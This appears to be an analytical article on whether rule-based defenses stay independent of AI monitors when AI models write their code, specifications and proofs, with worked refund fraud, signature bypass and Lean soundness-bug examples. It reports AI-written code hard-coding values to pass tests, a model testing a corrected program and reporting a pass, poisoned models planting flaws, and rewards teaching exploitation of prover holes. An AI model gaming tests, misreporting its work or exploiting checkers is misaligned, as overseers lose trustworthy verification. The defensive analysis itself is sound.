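# Do non-learned defenses stay independent when AI models write their code, specifications and audits?

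## Non-learned defenses and the ways AI models enter their making

A non-learned defense is a safeguard that runs on fixed rules or mathematics, with no trained model in it while it operates. Most ordinary computer security is of this kind, including passwords, encryption, file permissions and firewalls. These defenses matter to AI safety because they appear able to keep working even if an AI model errs or works against its owners. But since about 2024, AI models have come to write a large part of the world's new software, along with some of the code, specifications, tests and settings behind these safeguards.

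A digital signature check is one example of a non-learned defense. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret number called the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then run a short calculation that succeeds only if the private key produced the signature and the message hasn't changed since. As far as cryptographers know, forging a signature without the private key would take more computing power than anyone has.

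A formally verified access-control component decides whether a user or program may perform an action. Its builders write a formal specification, which states in a machine-checkable language what the program must do. For example, it might require that a request pass only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The builders then prove that the program meets the specification on every possible input. Leonardo de Moura gives two industrial examples of formal verification in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* Both use Lean, the programming language and proof system he started. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, verified the engine behind Cedar, its open-source language for access rules, and Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt.

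A firewall rule set is an ordered list of lines such as "allow traffic from the office network to port 443" and "drop everything else". The firewall checks each data packet's address, port and protocol against the list. The firewall program is the same everywhere, but the protection depends on the list, which somebody has to write for each network.

People rely on layers like these because AI agents can fail even when they have been given the right instructions. An agent is a program in which a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) chooses actions and calls tools to carry them out. AWS warns that agents may misread business rules or act outside their authority. Instructions in the agent's prompt help, but the model can misunderstand them, and hostile text in an email or web page can override them. *Cedar Policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*,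 a guide from the consultancy Xebia, therefore recommends a deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same request, before any tool runs. Rewording a request cannot make an invalid signature valid. People also hope that a model and a signature check will fail together only by chance, since the model fails because of its training and the check fails because of a bug or a stolen key.

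### Dependence while running and development-time dependence

Development-time dependence is reliance on a model while designing, writing, checking or configuring a defense, but not while running it. A defense can have a lot of this dependence and still contain no model.

AWS sells a gateway that intercepts every call an agent makes to a tool and checks it against Cedar policies. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the policies sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without touching the agent, and the team can also write them in plain language for automatic conversion to Cedar. Language models now do this sort of conversion. If one does it here, the gateway has a development-time dependence on the model, which converts each policy once, before it takes effect, and only Cedar runs afterward.

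Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a different setup on the same gateway. For each request, the gateway calls an AI guardrail service that returns confidence scores for content such as violence, and the policy decision uses those scores. The threshold in the policy is fixed, but a trained model produces the score it is compared with. A gateway set up this way depends on a model at runtime and is no longer a non-learned defense, even though its written rules look the same.

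If a defense depends on a model while running, the dependence is easy to detect because switching the model off changes what the defense does. Dependence during development can't be detected this way, since the same code runs identically whether a person or a model wrote it. Unless somebody kept a record, the code's origin is lost.

### A gateway and a monitor

The running example is a shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds. Every refund request goes through a gateway, which passes it to the payment system only if it carries a valid signature and a written policy allows it. A formally verified policy engine decides whether the policy allows the request. An AI monitor, which is a foundation model, reads the same requests and blocks any that look suspicious. The shop counts the gateway and the monitor as two layers of defense because a harmful request does damage only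 if it gets past both.

The written policy can be very short. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows a sample that permits a refund when the user is authenticated, has the role "refund-agent" and requests an amount below 200. Suppose the shop uses this policy.

### Seven entry points

AI models enter the making of non-learned defenses most obviously by writing their code. A model may write or patch the signature library, the policy engine or the network software that receives the request. De Moura's most striking example of the scale of AI-written code is a 100,000-line C compiler that parallel agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It boots Linux, and nobody has formally verified it.

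Models also write formal specifications. Lean's developers describe Anneal, a tool from a team at Google that lets programmers write Lean specifications in the comments of programs in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The team designed Anneal for AI agents, and Google's coding agent Antigravity has used it to write low-level Rust and prove that code sound. A single agent can therefore produce the code, its specification, and the proof that the two agree. The value of that proof depends largely on whether the specification is faithful, meaning that it allows exactly the required behavior. A misled specification copies the behavior of faulty code, so the faulty code passes verification.

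Writing proofs was long the laborious part of verification, and AI models have made it much less work. Ilya Sergey at the National University of Singapore verified a safety component of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude, Anthropic's model, repaired proofs and handled the routine cases. The project took 27 working days against an estimate of five to six months without AI, though Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies. De Moura reports an experiment in which Claude converted the compression library zlib to Lean with little human guidance and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. The theorem covers sizes only up to about a gigabyte, a limit Claude set because it was enough to finish the proof. The theorem would also hold for two programs that only copied the data, so it matters that the Lean version also passed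 zlib's existing tests.

Before anyone relies on an AI-written proof, a program called a proof checker checks it and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. The checker's guarantee ends at the verification boundary, the line between code covered by machine-checked proofs and code trusted without them. In the shop's gateway, the policy engine is inside that boundary, but the software that unpacks the request and passes it to the engine is probably outside.

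Where there is no proof, people rely on tests, which a model can undermine in two ways. It can write code just to pass the tests. De Moura says the AI-written compiler contains hard-coded values meant to satisfy its test suite. It can also write both the code and the tests, and carry the same misreading of the requirement into both. He points out that tests that share the code's wrong assumptions miss the resulting errors.

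Code review has shifted quickly towards AI models. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who analyzed work records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. By then, 80% of the companies used some AI tool for code review. Agents left 23.3% of all review comments but opened only 10.8% of merge requests, so by these two counts they had a larger part in checking code than in writing it. Humans still did most of the reviewing, but they were under strain. The average time from submitting a change to merging it had grown by 49% after agents arrived, which is a strong incentive to give agents more of the reviewing.

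The written policy comes from configuration. AWS's service translates English into Cedar. According to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article, it also validates the result against the gateway's schema and flags policies that are too permissive or too restrictive before they take effect. This analysis should catch a rule that lets everyone do everything, but it has much less evidence of an error when a rule is sensible in itself and differs only from what the shop meant.

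The last of the seven ways is operator training. The person at the shop who replaces keys, answers alarms and grants exceptions learned the job from manuals, courses and, increasingly, an AI assistant. Bad advice to that person can make even a perfect gateway ineffective without any change to its code, and it is harder to trace afterwards than a problem introduced in any of the other six ways.

Applied to the shop, the entry points look like this. The faults are invented, though all are of ordinary kinds.

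| Part of the setup | Where a model may have entered | A fault that could result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Library code and its tests | The check accepts a malformed signature |
| Policy engine | Specification, code, proof | The proof is valid, but the specification permits requests with a missing field |
| Written policy | Translation from English | The limit applies to each refund, when the shop meant a daily total |
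| Keys and settings | Setup scripts, review of changes | An old key still works after its replacement |
| Operators | Manuals, courses, an assistant's answers | Staff turn off a check to silence a false alarm |
| AI monitor | The model runs in operation | A harmful request passes as routine |

The shop's manager asks for "refunds up to 200 a day per customer", but a model turns this into the sample policy, which only checks that each request is below 200. An agent under a fraudster's influence then sends ten requests for 199 each. The signatures are valid, and the engine applies the policy exactly as its proof guarantees. If the monitor belongs to the same family of models and interprets the manager's sentence the same way, it also treats all ten refunds as within the limit. Both layers then fail because of the same misreading, and the shop loses the money.

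Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that several safeguards fail together from one shared cause. It can happen without malice, but De Moura also describes a deliberate version, in which an adversary poisons a model's training data or breaks into the service that supplies the model, and so plants subtle flaws in every system the model touches.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Let p1 be the share of harmful requests that the gateway lets through and p2 the share that the monitor lets through. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is p1·p2. If they do not, the formula needs a second term:

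P(both fail) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two failures. The formula above comes from scoring each layer 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. The covariance of the two scores is P(both fail) − p1·p2, and the standard deviation of each score is √(p(1−p)), where p is that layer's failure probability. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, so multiplying out gives the formula.

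With p1 = p2 = 0.01 and independent failures, the probability that a harmful request gets past both layers is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1, which most statisticians would call weak, raises it to about 0.0011, eleven times as much. The monitor then misses about 11% of the harmful requests that get past the gateway, instead of 1%. At ρ = 1 the second layer adds nothing. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a measured system.

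The same correlation matters more when the layers are better. If both failure rates fall tenfold, to 0.001, the joint failure rate under independence falls a hundredfold, to 0.000001. With ρ still at 0.1, it falls only to about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times what independence predicts. Multiplying small failure rates can therefore overstate how safe a stack of defenses is. N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs for one task and takes the majority answer, relies on the same multiplication, but separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

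The formula does not show that AI authorship makes a system worse. Human programmers share textbooks, libraries and bad habits, so ρ was never zero, and models may lower p1 and p2 while raising ρ. If two layers made by people each fail on 2% of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.05, their joint failure rate is about 0.0014. If AI help halved the individual rates and doubled the correlation, the joint rate would fall to the 0.0011 above. Finding out whether real systems behave this way would require measuring all three quantities.

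### How much of the code AI now writes

Companies publish large figures for the share of their code that AI writes, nearly all self-reported. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, which engineers then review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* gives the earlier figures as 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the fall of 2025. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

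Later figures are higher. Apexa Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to the company's stock-market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The filing also lists code review and the automation of safety audits among Claude's uses, so one family of models is already at several of the entry points at Anthropic. In Russia, Yandex reported that AI wrote 90% of its new lines of code in November, according to Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

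Readers have good reason to discount these numbers somewhat. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", does not state how much of the code reaches production without human changes, and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also sells the coding tool that the figure promotes. Because its May figure counts merged code and its September figure counts contributions, the rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change of measure. Surveys give lower estimates. In one by the software company Sonar, 1,149 professionals estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares that estimate with Google's and concludes that the industry-wide share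 remains unmeasured.

Data from code-hosting platforms avoid some of these problems. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub, the largest such platform, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* reports that GitHub detected AI involvement in about 40 to 44% of merged pull requests in TypeScript, Python and Rust, compared with 21 to 34% in Java, C# and C++. The Rust figure is relevant because Microsoft chose Rust for the rewrite of SymCrypt, but it is an average over all Rust projects and doesn't show how Microsoft works.

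None of this evidence covers security software separately. The closest is a count in AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026), which covers a million repositories of critical open-source code. The share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The true share is probably higher, because such a count would miss developers who paste in a model's output without crediting it.

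### What security projects allow

Some cryptographic and network software projects have set rules on AI contributions, and these rules differ widely. OpenSSL, whose library handles encryption for a large part of the internet, adopted a policy in June 2026 that permits them. OpenSSL (2026) attributes the timing to a rise in pull requests that appeared to come from AI models, which its legal agreement with contributors was not written to cover. It also credits AI models with finding many of the vulnerabilities it had recently fixed. Anyone who submits a non-trivial amount of AI-generated material must sign a new agreement and add an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and the model. The policy also requires a human to read, understand and test the output, and requires AI-generated code to come with appropriate tests. It does not specify who writes those tests, so the model that wrote a patch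 may also write its tests.

OpenJCEPlus is an IBM project that supplies cryptography to Java programs. Its *AI-Assisted Contributions Guide* permits AI-generated code throughout the codebase, subject to validation, but approves only one tool, called Bob. This restriction probably simplifies legal and quality control. It also increases the risk of common-mode failure, because all the AI-written code comes from one source, unless Bob uses several models.

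NLnet Labs makes software for the internet's naming system, including the part that checks signatures on names. Its *LLM Policy* (2026) is at the strict end, barring AI output from code and documentation with one exception: a suggested fix attached to a bug report, where it helps to locate the fault. The policy does permit contributors to use models for analysis and review, so models can still influence the software through review.

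OpenSSL's "Assisted-by" line may prove the most useful of these measures for studying independence, because it attaches a model's name to a change. With enough such lines, a researcher could measure how much of a signature check came from the same model as the monitor used alongside it. However, the line relies on contributors' honesty, and OpenSSL introduced it largely in response to copyright problems.

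## The view that a small proof checker makes authorship irrelevant

OpenSSL's "Assisted-by" line is useful only if people can learn something about code from knowing who wrote it. Some computer scientists argue that they can't once the code has a machine-checked proof. If a small trusted program has confirmed that a signature check meets its specification, the check is equally safe whether a cryptographer or an AI model wrote it. One model could then write the shop's gateway and serve as its monitor, and the gateway would still block every request that its specification forbids.

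### Proof-carrying code

The argument is much older than AI coding. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula asked how a computer could safely run a program from an untrusted source. One existing method was to check for a digital signature from a known author. Necula considered this weak because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

He proposed that the author send a proof along with the program. The recipient first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. A standard procedure turns the program and the policy into one logical formula, the verification condition. A proof of that formula, which the author must find, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The recipient recomputes the formula from the program that arrived, checks that the proof proves it, and can then run the program any number of times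 without further checks.

Tampering with the program or the proof will normally make the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy. Finding a proof can take great effort, but checking one is mechanical. Necula estimated that a simple checker needed only a couple of pages of code.

He tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out network packets. His policy mainly covered memory access, so a filter could have had a valid proof and still let the wrong packets through. Every later version of the argument has the same limit, because a proof guarantees only the properties someone specified.

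### How Lean checks a proof

Lean applies this division of labor to whole programs. Suppose an AI agent proposes a new policy engine for the shop's gateway.

1. Somebody writes the theorem that the engine has to satisfy, here that it allows a request only if some rule permits it and none forbids it.
2. The agent writes the engine and a proof of the theorem. It normally writes the proof as short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to treat each kind of rule as a separate case.
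3. Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, a long expression that spells out every step and the facts it relies on.
4. The kernel, which is Lean's proof checker, works through the proof term. One of its rules is that "A implies B" and "A" together give "B". If the agent has proved something slightly different from A, the kernel rejects the step.
5. The kernel compares the final conclusion with the theorem and accepts the proof only if they match.

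This calculation uses no information about the author. An agent could still cheat by declaring a convenient assumption as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a legitimate proof should need at most the three standard ones.

De Moura puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely, so users don't need to trust the AI or the automated tools that helped find the proof. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) says he would choose AI-generated code with a proof over handwritten code without one, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He imagines that people will stop reading the AI's code, just as they no longer read the machine code that a compiler produces.

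Kleppmann uses seL4, the verified core of an operating system, to show how laborious proofs used to be. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. He argues that models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes in them do no damage.

De Moura extends the argument to a malicious author, such as a model with poisoned training data. Reviewers can miss a carefully hidden flaw, and an attacker who has studied the tests can write code that passes them. A proof has to cover every input, so code that violates its specification has no valid proof. Some practical evidence suggests that proofs catch errors that models overlook. Category, which verified critical parts of the Monad blockchain, reports that the work exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. This is the company's own account, and it concerns the model's ordinary mistakes, not deliberate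 ones.

### Why a specification can be short

People still have to read the specification, and the argument depends on this being much easier than reading the code. It often is, because a specification describes a result and leaves out the method. A specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Those conditions stay the same even if a programmer replaces a ten-line routine with a thousand-line one tuned for a particular processor.

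When no short description exists, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. A person and a model write this simple version together, then the model writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same answer. For the gateway, the simple version could test every rule in turn, while the fast one uses an index to skip rules that can't apply. The shop's staff would only have to understand the simple version.

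Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes this as a way for people to oversee work that is too long for them to read. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and hundreds of pages to prove. A person can check that the formal version of that line expresses the right claim and let the kernel check the proof. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

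In the sorting example, if the author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Kleppmann accepts that verification moves the difficulty to the specification, and that a model translating between English and formal language may lose subtleties. He thinks this risk is manageable but gives no error rate, and researchers have only recently begun to measure one.

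### Cryptographic algorithms and test vectors

Cryptographers have long separated designing an algorithm from programming it. The US standards agency NIST chose AES, one of the most widely used ciphers, through a public competition that ran from 1997 to 2000. Teams submitted fifteen designs, and cryptographers around the world tried to break them. A model that writes an AES program today may implement the design correctly or incorrectly, but it has no influence on the design itself.

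Published test vectors catch most of the mistakes. A test vector is a set of inputs and the correct output. AES relies on a table of 256 entries, and encrypting one block with a 128-bit key uses the table 160 times. If a model gets one entry wrong, a random block will use that entry with probability 1 − (255/256)^160, or about 47%, and the output will then almost certainly be wrong. Twenty random test vectors would miss the error about four times in a million. The vectors also come from outside the model, so they can't contain its misreading of the standard, as its own tests might.

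Test vectors compare outputs, so they miss leaks through timing. De Moura gives the example of an AI-rewritten encryption library that passes every test but takes different code paths depending on the bits of the secret key. An attacker who times the program may be able to work out the key. The gateway's signature check is safe from this problem because it uses only the public key. But the program that signs the requests uses the private key, and if it leaks that key, a fraudster can produce signatures that even a perfect gateway will accept.

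Vectors made from valid inputs also miss errors in handling malformed ones. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, a signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). The checker must first reject any pair in which either number lies outside the range from 1 to n − 1, where n is a fixed large prime. It then computes

u1 = z/s and u2 = r/s (modulo n),

where z comes from the message, and accepts the signature if the point u1·G + u2·Q has an x-coordinate equal to r. Here G is a fixed public point on a curve and Q is the public key.

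If a model leaves out the range test, a fraudster can send r = 0 and s = 0. Programs often compute 1/s as s^(n−2), which gives 0 instead of an error when s is 0. Both u1 and u2 are then 0, and the sum is the curve's zero point. If the program stores that point's x-coordinate as 0, it equals r, and the program accepts the signature for any message and any public key. Tests that use valid signatures would still pass, because a valid signature never contains a zero. A good test set also includes malformed signatures, but only the kinds that somebody thought of.

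A proof can close both gaps if the specification covers them. For signatures, the specification would have to require that the program accept a pair only when all the conditions in the standard hold. For timing, it would have to forbid any step that depends on the secret key. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt shows that such proofs can be maintained as real code changes. According to Lean, a tool called Aeneas translates the engineers' ordinary Rust code into Lean, and the proofs adapt when the engineers optimize it for new hardware.

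### What the shop must still trust

Formal verification could have prevented the shop's loss from the ten refunds of 199. Suppose the manager had asked for a proof that the approved refunds for one customer never exceed 200 in a day. Two refunds of 199 under the sample policy would make that theorem false. No model, honest or not, could have produced a valid proof, and the shop would have found the mistake before using the policy. But this depends on the theorem limiting the daily total. If the model that wrote the policy had also written the theorem from the same misreading, the checker would have accepted the proof.

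Even with the right theorem, the shop relies on several things that the proof does not establish:

- **The specification.** It has to be faithful, and someone has to make sure that the agent did not quietly change it.
- **The kernel.** A flaw in it could affect every proof that depends on it. De Moura adds that the company supplying the AI should not also supply the verification, since it would have a conflict of interest.
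- **The translation and the compiler.** The proof is about Lean code, but the gateway runs machine code. If the engineers wrote the program in Rust, the shop also relies on Aeneas to have translated it correctly.
- **The hardware and the operating system.** The proof assumes that the processor carries out instructions properly and that nothing else alters the program's memory.

Supporters of this view can reply that the list is short and mostly the same for every program. Thousands of projects share one kernel and a few compilers, so each improvement to them benefits everybody. Only the specification is particular to the shop, so its staff can concentrate on that.

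### Soundness bugs and independent re-checkers

A kernel is also a program, so it can have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Because any statement follows from a contradiction, someone who uses one such bug to prove a contradiction can then "prove" that any program meets any specification.

Kleppmann answers that the checker is small and itself verified. This is only partly true of Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro (2024) rewrote the checker in Lean to prove theorems about it, and reported a proof of correctness for parts of it. Still, Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the checker of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. The developers of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs in Rocq's checker.

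In the summer of 2026 people began to find bugs in Lean 4 with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a soundness bug that Lean's developers fixed on July 22. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The developers fixed another soundness bug on July 28, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes three more that they fixed by August 10.

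A later problem was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem next to the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays for a correct proof. The security company found the cause, a flaw in how Lean cuts up strings, while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

The main response to these bugs is to check the same proof with more than one kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this for high-risk cases, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. A person writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, which isolates malicious code from the rest of the computer. It exports the proof term, confirms that the theorem matches the trusted file, and runs the proof through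 Lean's kernel. It can also run the proof through nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, only one of the two kernels has to be correct when nanoda is on.

The bug that the developers fixed on July 28 was a hard test of this arrangement. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug behind it could get past comparator. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but a week-old copy of it still accepted the false proof, which also exploited a second, unrelated bug in nanoda. An up-to-date copy would have rejected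 the proof.

Supporters of re-checking can fairly count this as a success, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report, and anyone who had stored a proof could recheck it with the corrected version. But the case also shows that an author with AI help can combine bugs in separate checkers. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

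How much a second checker adds depends on how it was written. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as the official kernel because he had ported that code from it. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore describes it as "not really an independent implementation". The number of alternatives has grown quickly. Joachim Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the arena in February, three of them complete. By November the arena listed 36 entries, which it tests on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones.

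Fifteen of the entries, including the official kernel and nanoda, reject all 97 invalid proofs. But six entries accept the same invalid proof, although they are written in five programming languages. Judging by their names, the six belong to four families, so at least some are probably related. AI may also have written some of the new checkers. One of the six uses Vow, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes as a language for AI agents.

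These bugs are a much smaller threat when the author is careless rather than deceptive. The Collatz proof worked only because it sent a specially built definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have caught the error. A model that misunderstands a theorem is very unlikely to do this by accident. If the author wants to deceive, the shop needs current versions of at least two checkers that do not share code.

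## The view that the dependence returns through what the checker takes for granted

Two sound checkers can both accept a proof and the shop can still lose money, because both start from the same theorem and neither has any information about what the manager wanted. People who hold the opposing view can grant that a small kernel makes the authorship of a proof irrelevant. They deny that this extends to everything the kernel takes as given. Their argument has four steps:

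1. A proof shows that the code inside the verification boundary meets its specification, provided that certain assumptions hold.
2. AI models increasingly write the specification, the assumptions and the code outside the boundary, as well as the proof.
3. Models of one family learned from much the same data, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes.
4. A mistake in the specification, in an assumption or outside the boundary doesn't make the proof fail. The same mistake can therefore enter the gateway, its tests and the monitor without any checker rejecting anything.

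Steps 1 and 4 follow from what a proof is, and the growth of AI-written code and specifications supports step 2. Step 3 is a claim about how models behave, and only experiments can settle it.

### Three errors that leave the proof valid

Suppose the manager learns from the ten refunds of 199 and asks a model for a theorem that limits the daily total. The model writes that approved refunds for one customer number never exceed 200 in a day. But the shop issues a new customer number for every purchase made without an account, so a fraudster with ten such purchases can be refunded up to 200 a day on each of ten numbers. The specification is wrong because it treats a customer and a customer number as the same thing.

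An assumption can fail even when the specification is right. The proof might assume that the engine records each refund before it considers the next request. But the shop runs two copies of the gateway to cope with busy periods. Two requests for 199 arrive together, both copies read a total of zero for that day, and both approve.

A program outside the boundary unpacks each request into fields before it reaches the engine. An agent under a fraudster's influence sends a request with two "amount" fields, 19 and 1,900. The program keeps the first, so the engine correctly approves a refund of 19, but the payment system keeps the last and sends the customer 1,900.

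People make all three of these mistakes too, but the argument is about who might notice them. A person who writes tests for someone else's theorem may happen to wonder about customers without accounts, but if two copies of one model write the theorem and the tests and a third watches the requests, perhaps the question never comes up.

### The case that formal code can also be careless

In 2026 several proof engineers, who write machine-checked proofs professionally, warned against treating formal verification as a cure for careless AI-written code. One reason they gave was that it's easy to define a concept badly and so prove something useless. For example, somebody might prove that a translation from Python into Lean preserves a program's behavior, but assume that the program always finishes.

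The program that a model verifies may also differ from the one that people run. The engineers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini wrote a correct version of the program, ran the test on that version and reported that the test passed. This is one anecdote about an old model, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

They also think it is hard to decide how far down a proof should reach. A theorem about the gateway's machine code has to describe the processor, and the description may be wrong. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses one row of memory so often that bits in neighboring rows change, which ordinary descriptions of a computer don't allow for. Engineers can add such details, but then people have a longer specification to review. This weakens the claim that a specification is short enough for people to check,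 at least for theorems about whole systems.

Their last complaint is that interactive theorem provers, such as Lean, are not adversarially robust. An author who only wants a proof accepted can abuse features meant for honest users. ACL2, an older prover, lets users vouch for code that it hasn't checked, and the engineers used this to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of another prover, Agda, had received 83 reports of proofs of false statements, nine of them still open. Training that rewards a model for every accepted proof could teach it to exploit such weaknesses, even if nobody planted a flaw.

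Other Lean users replied that this last problem reflects the developers' priorities rather than a fundamental difficulty. One thought Lean was already much closer to robust than other systems and knew of no holes in its kernel. The bugs found in the summer of 2026 have made the claim about the kernel out of date, but comparator and the separate checkers support the claim about robustness. Another user replied that programmers could write their software in Lean from the start, so that only the compiler could introduce a mismatch between the verified program and the running one. The engineers agreed that this would make things simpler but expected most programmers to stay with Python and TypeScript.

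One of the people who replied writes his main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes in them are his own and, he hopes, random. This habit bears directly on step 3. The statements can still be wrong, but they have a different source of error from the code and the proof, which is what the shop needs from a second layer.

Better checkers can answer the complaints about robustness, but not those about badly defined concepts and mismatched programs.

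### Nuclear rules on common-cause failure

Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A reactor's protection system has several copies of the same equipment, so that one broken part can't stop it from shutting the reactor down. But a software mistake is present in every copy and can make them all fail at once. Regulators call this a common-cause failure, which means much the same as a common-mode failure.

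Engineers still use the method that Preckshot set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994). They divide the system into blocks, where a block is the smallest part whose internal failures won't spread to other equipment. They then assume that all identical blocks fail at once, with the most harmful credible outputs, and work out whether the rest of the plant can cope. They don't have to explain how the failure happened.

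The method depends on which blocks count as identical. Preckshot treats two blocks as identical unless a common failure is acceptably unlikely, and forbids engineers to multiply the failure probabilities of identical blocks. Under this rule, the shop's manager cannot use p1·p2 for the gateway and the monitor until somebody has documented the case that they differ.

Such a case can draw on six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals (what each system measures) and software. Preckshot ranks the ways to achieve each kind. For people, using a different company counts most, followed by different managers, programmers and testers, in that order. For software, different algorithms and logic count most, and a different programming language counts least because modern languages have become so alike.

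The NRC later found that the method was hard to apply. Its *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) reports that plant owners typically concluded that human diversity was the kind they could claim with the least regulatory uncertainty. AI authorship threatens this kind most directly. Two companies with separate managers and programmers are less diverse than they look if both accept code from the same model. The NRC also lists requirements, specifications and sets of tools, along with people, as sources of common faults, so a shared model could introduce such faults through several of these sources.

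The current guidance, NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), is stricter about tools. An applicant can rule out a common-cause failure on grounds of diversity only if the diverse parts share no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all. A coding model would seem to be such a tool.

Instead of using diversity, an applicant can satisfy the NRC by testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs, justifying some other technique, or showing that the failure would add little risk. A machine-checked proof resembles the exhaustive test because it covers every input. But the NRC requires the tested system to represent the installed one accurately and to perform the same functions. A proof about the policy engine alone would leave out the program that unpacks the requests, so it would not rule out the refund of 1,900.

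### Avionics rules on independence and tools

Aviation regulators focus more on how people develop the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) recognizes as one acceptable way to meet the rules. Software gets a level from A to E, with A for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. At higher levels, developers must meet more of the standard's objectives "with independence", which leocamello's *DO-178C Traceability* explains as verification by someone or something other than the developer. It is unclear whether a second session of the model that wrote the code would qualify, since it has no memory of writing the code but has the same training.

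A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools. If a tool does work that people would otherwise check, its users may have to qualify it by producing evidence that it works as required. The requirements are stricter for tools that could do more harm, so they are stricter for development tools, which can put an error into the aircraft's software, than for verification tools, which can only miss one. EASA's table places a development tool for level A software at TQL-1, the strictest of five qualification levels, and verification tools at TQL-4 or TQL-5.

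This distinction assumes that the two tools are separate. If one model both writes and checks the code, the checking role has lighter requirements, but a single misreading can cause an error and keep the check from catching it. Qualifying a large language model at any strict level would also be difficult, since the same prompt can produce different code each time.

Regulators have started to address AI tools, though mostly in general terms. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposed that AI-based tools may need no qualification if somebody verifies their outputs "fully and independently". Without such verification, a tool whose outputs are relied on should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't define "independently". If a model's code passed a full set of tests written by another copy of the same model,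 a regulator would have to decide whether that verification was independent.

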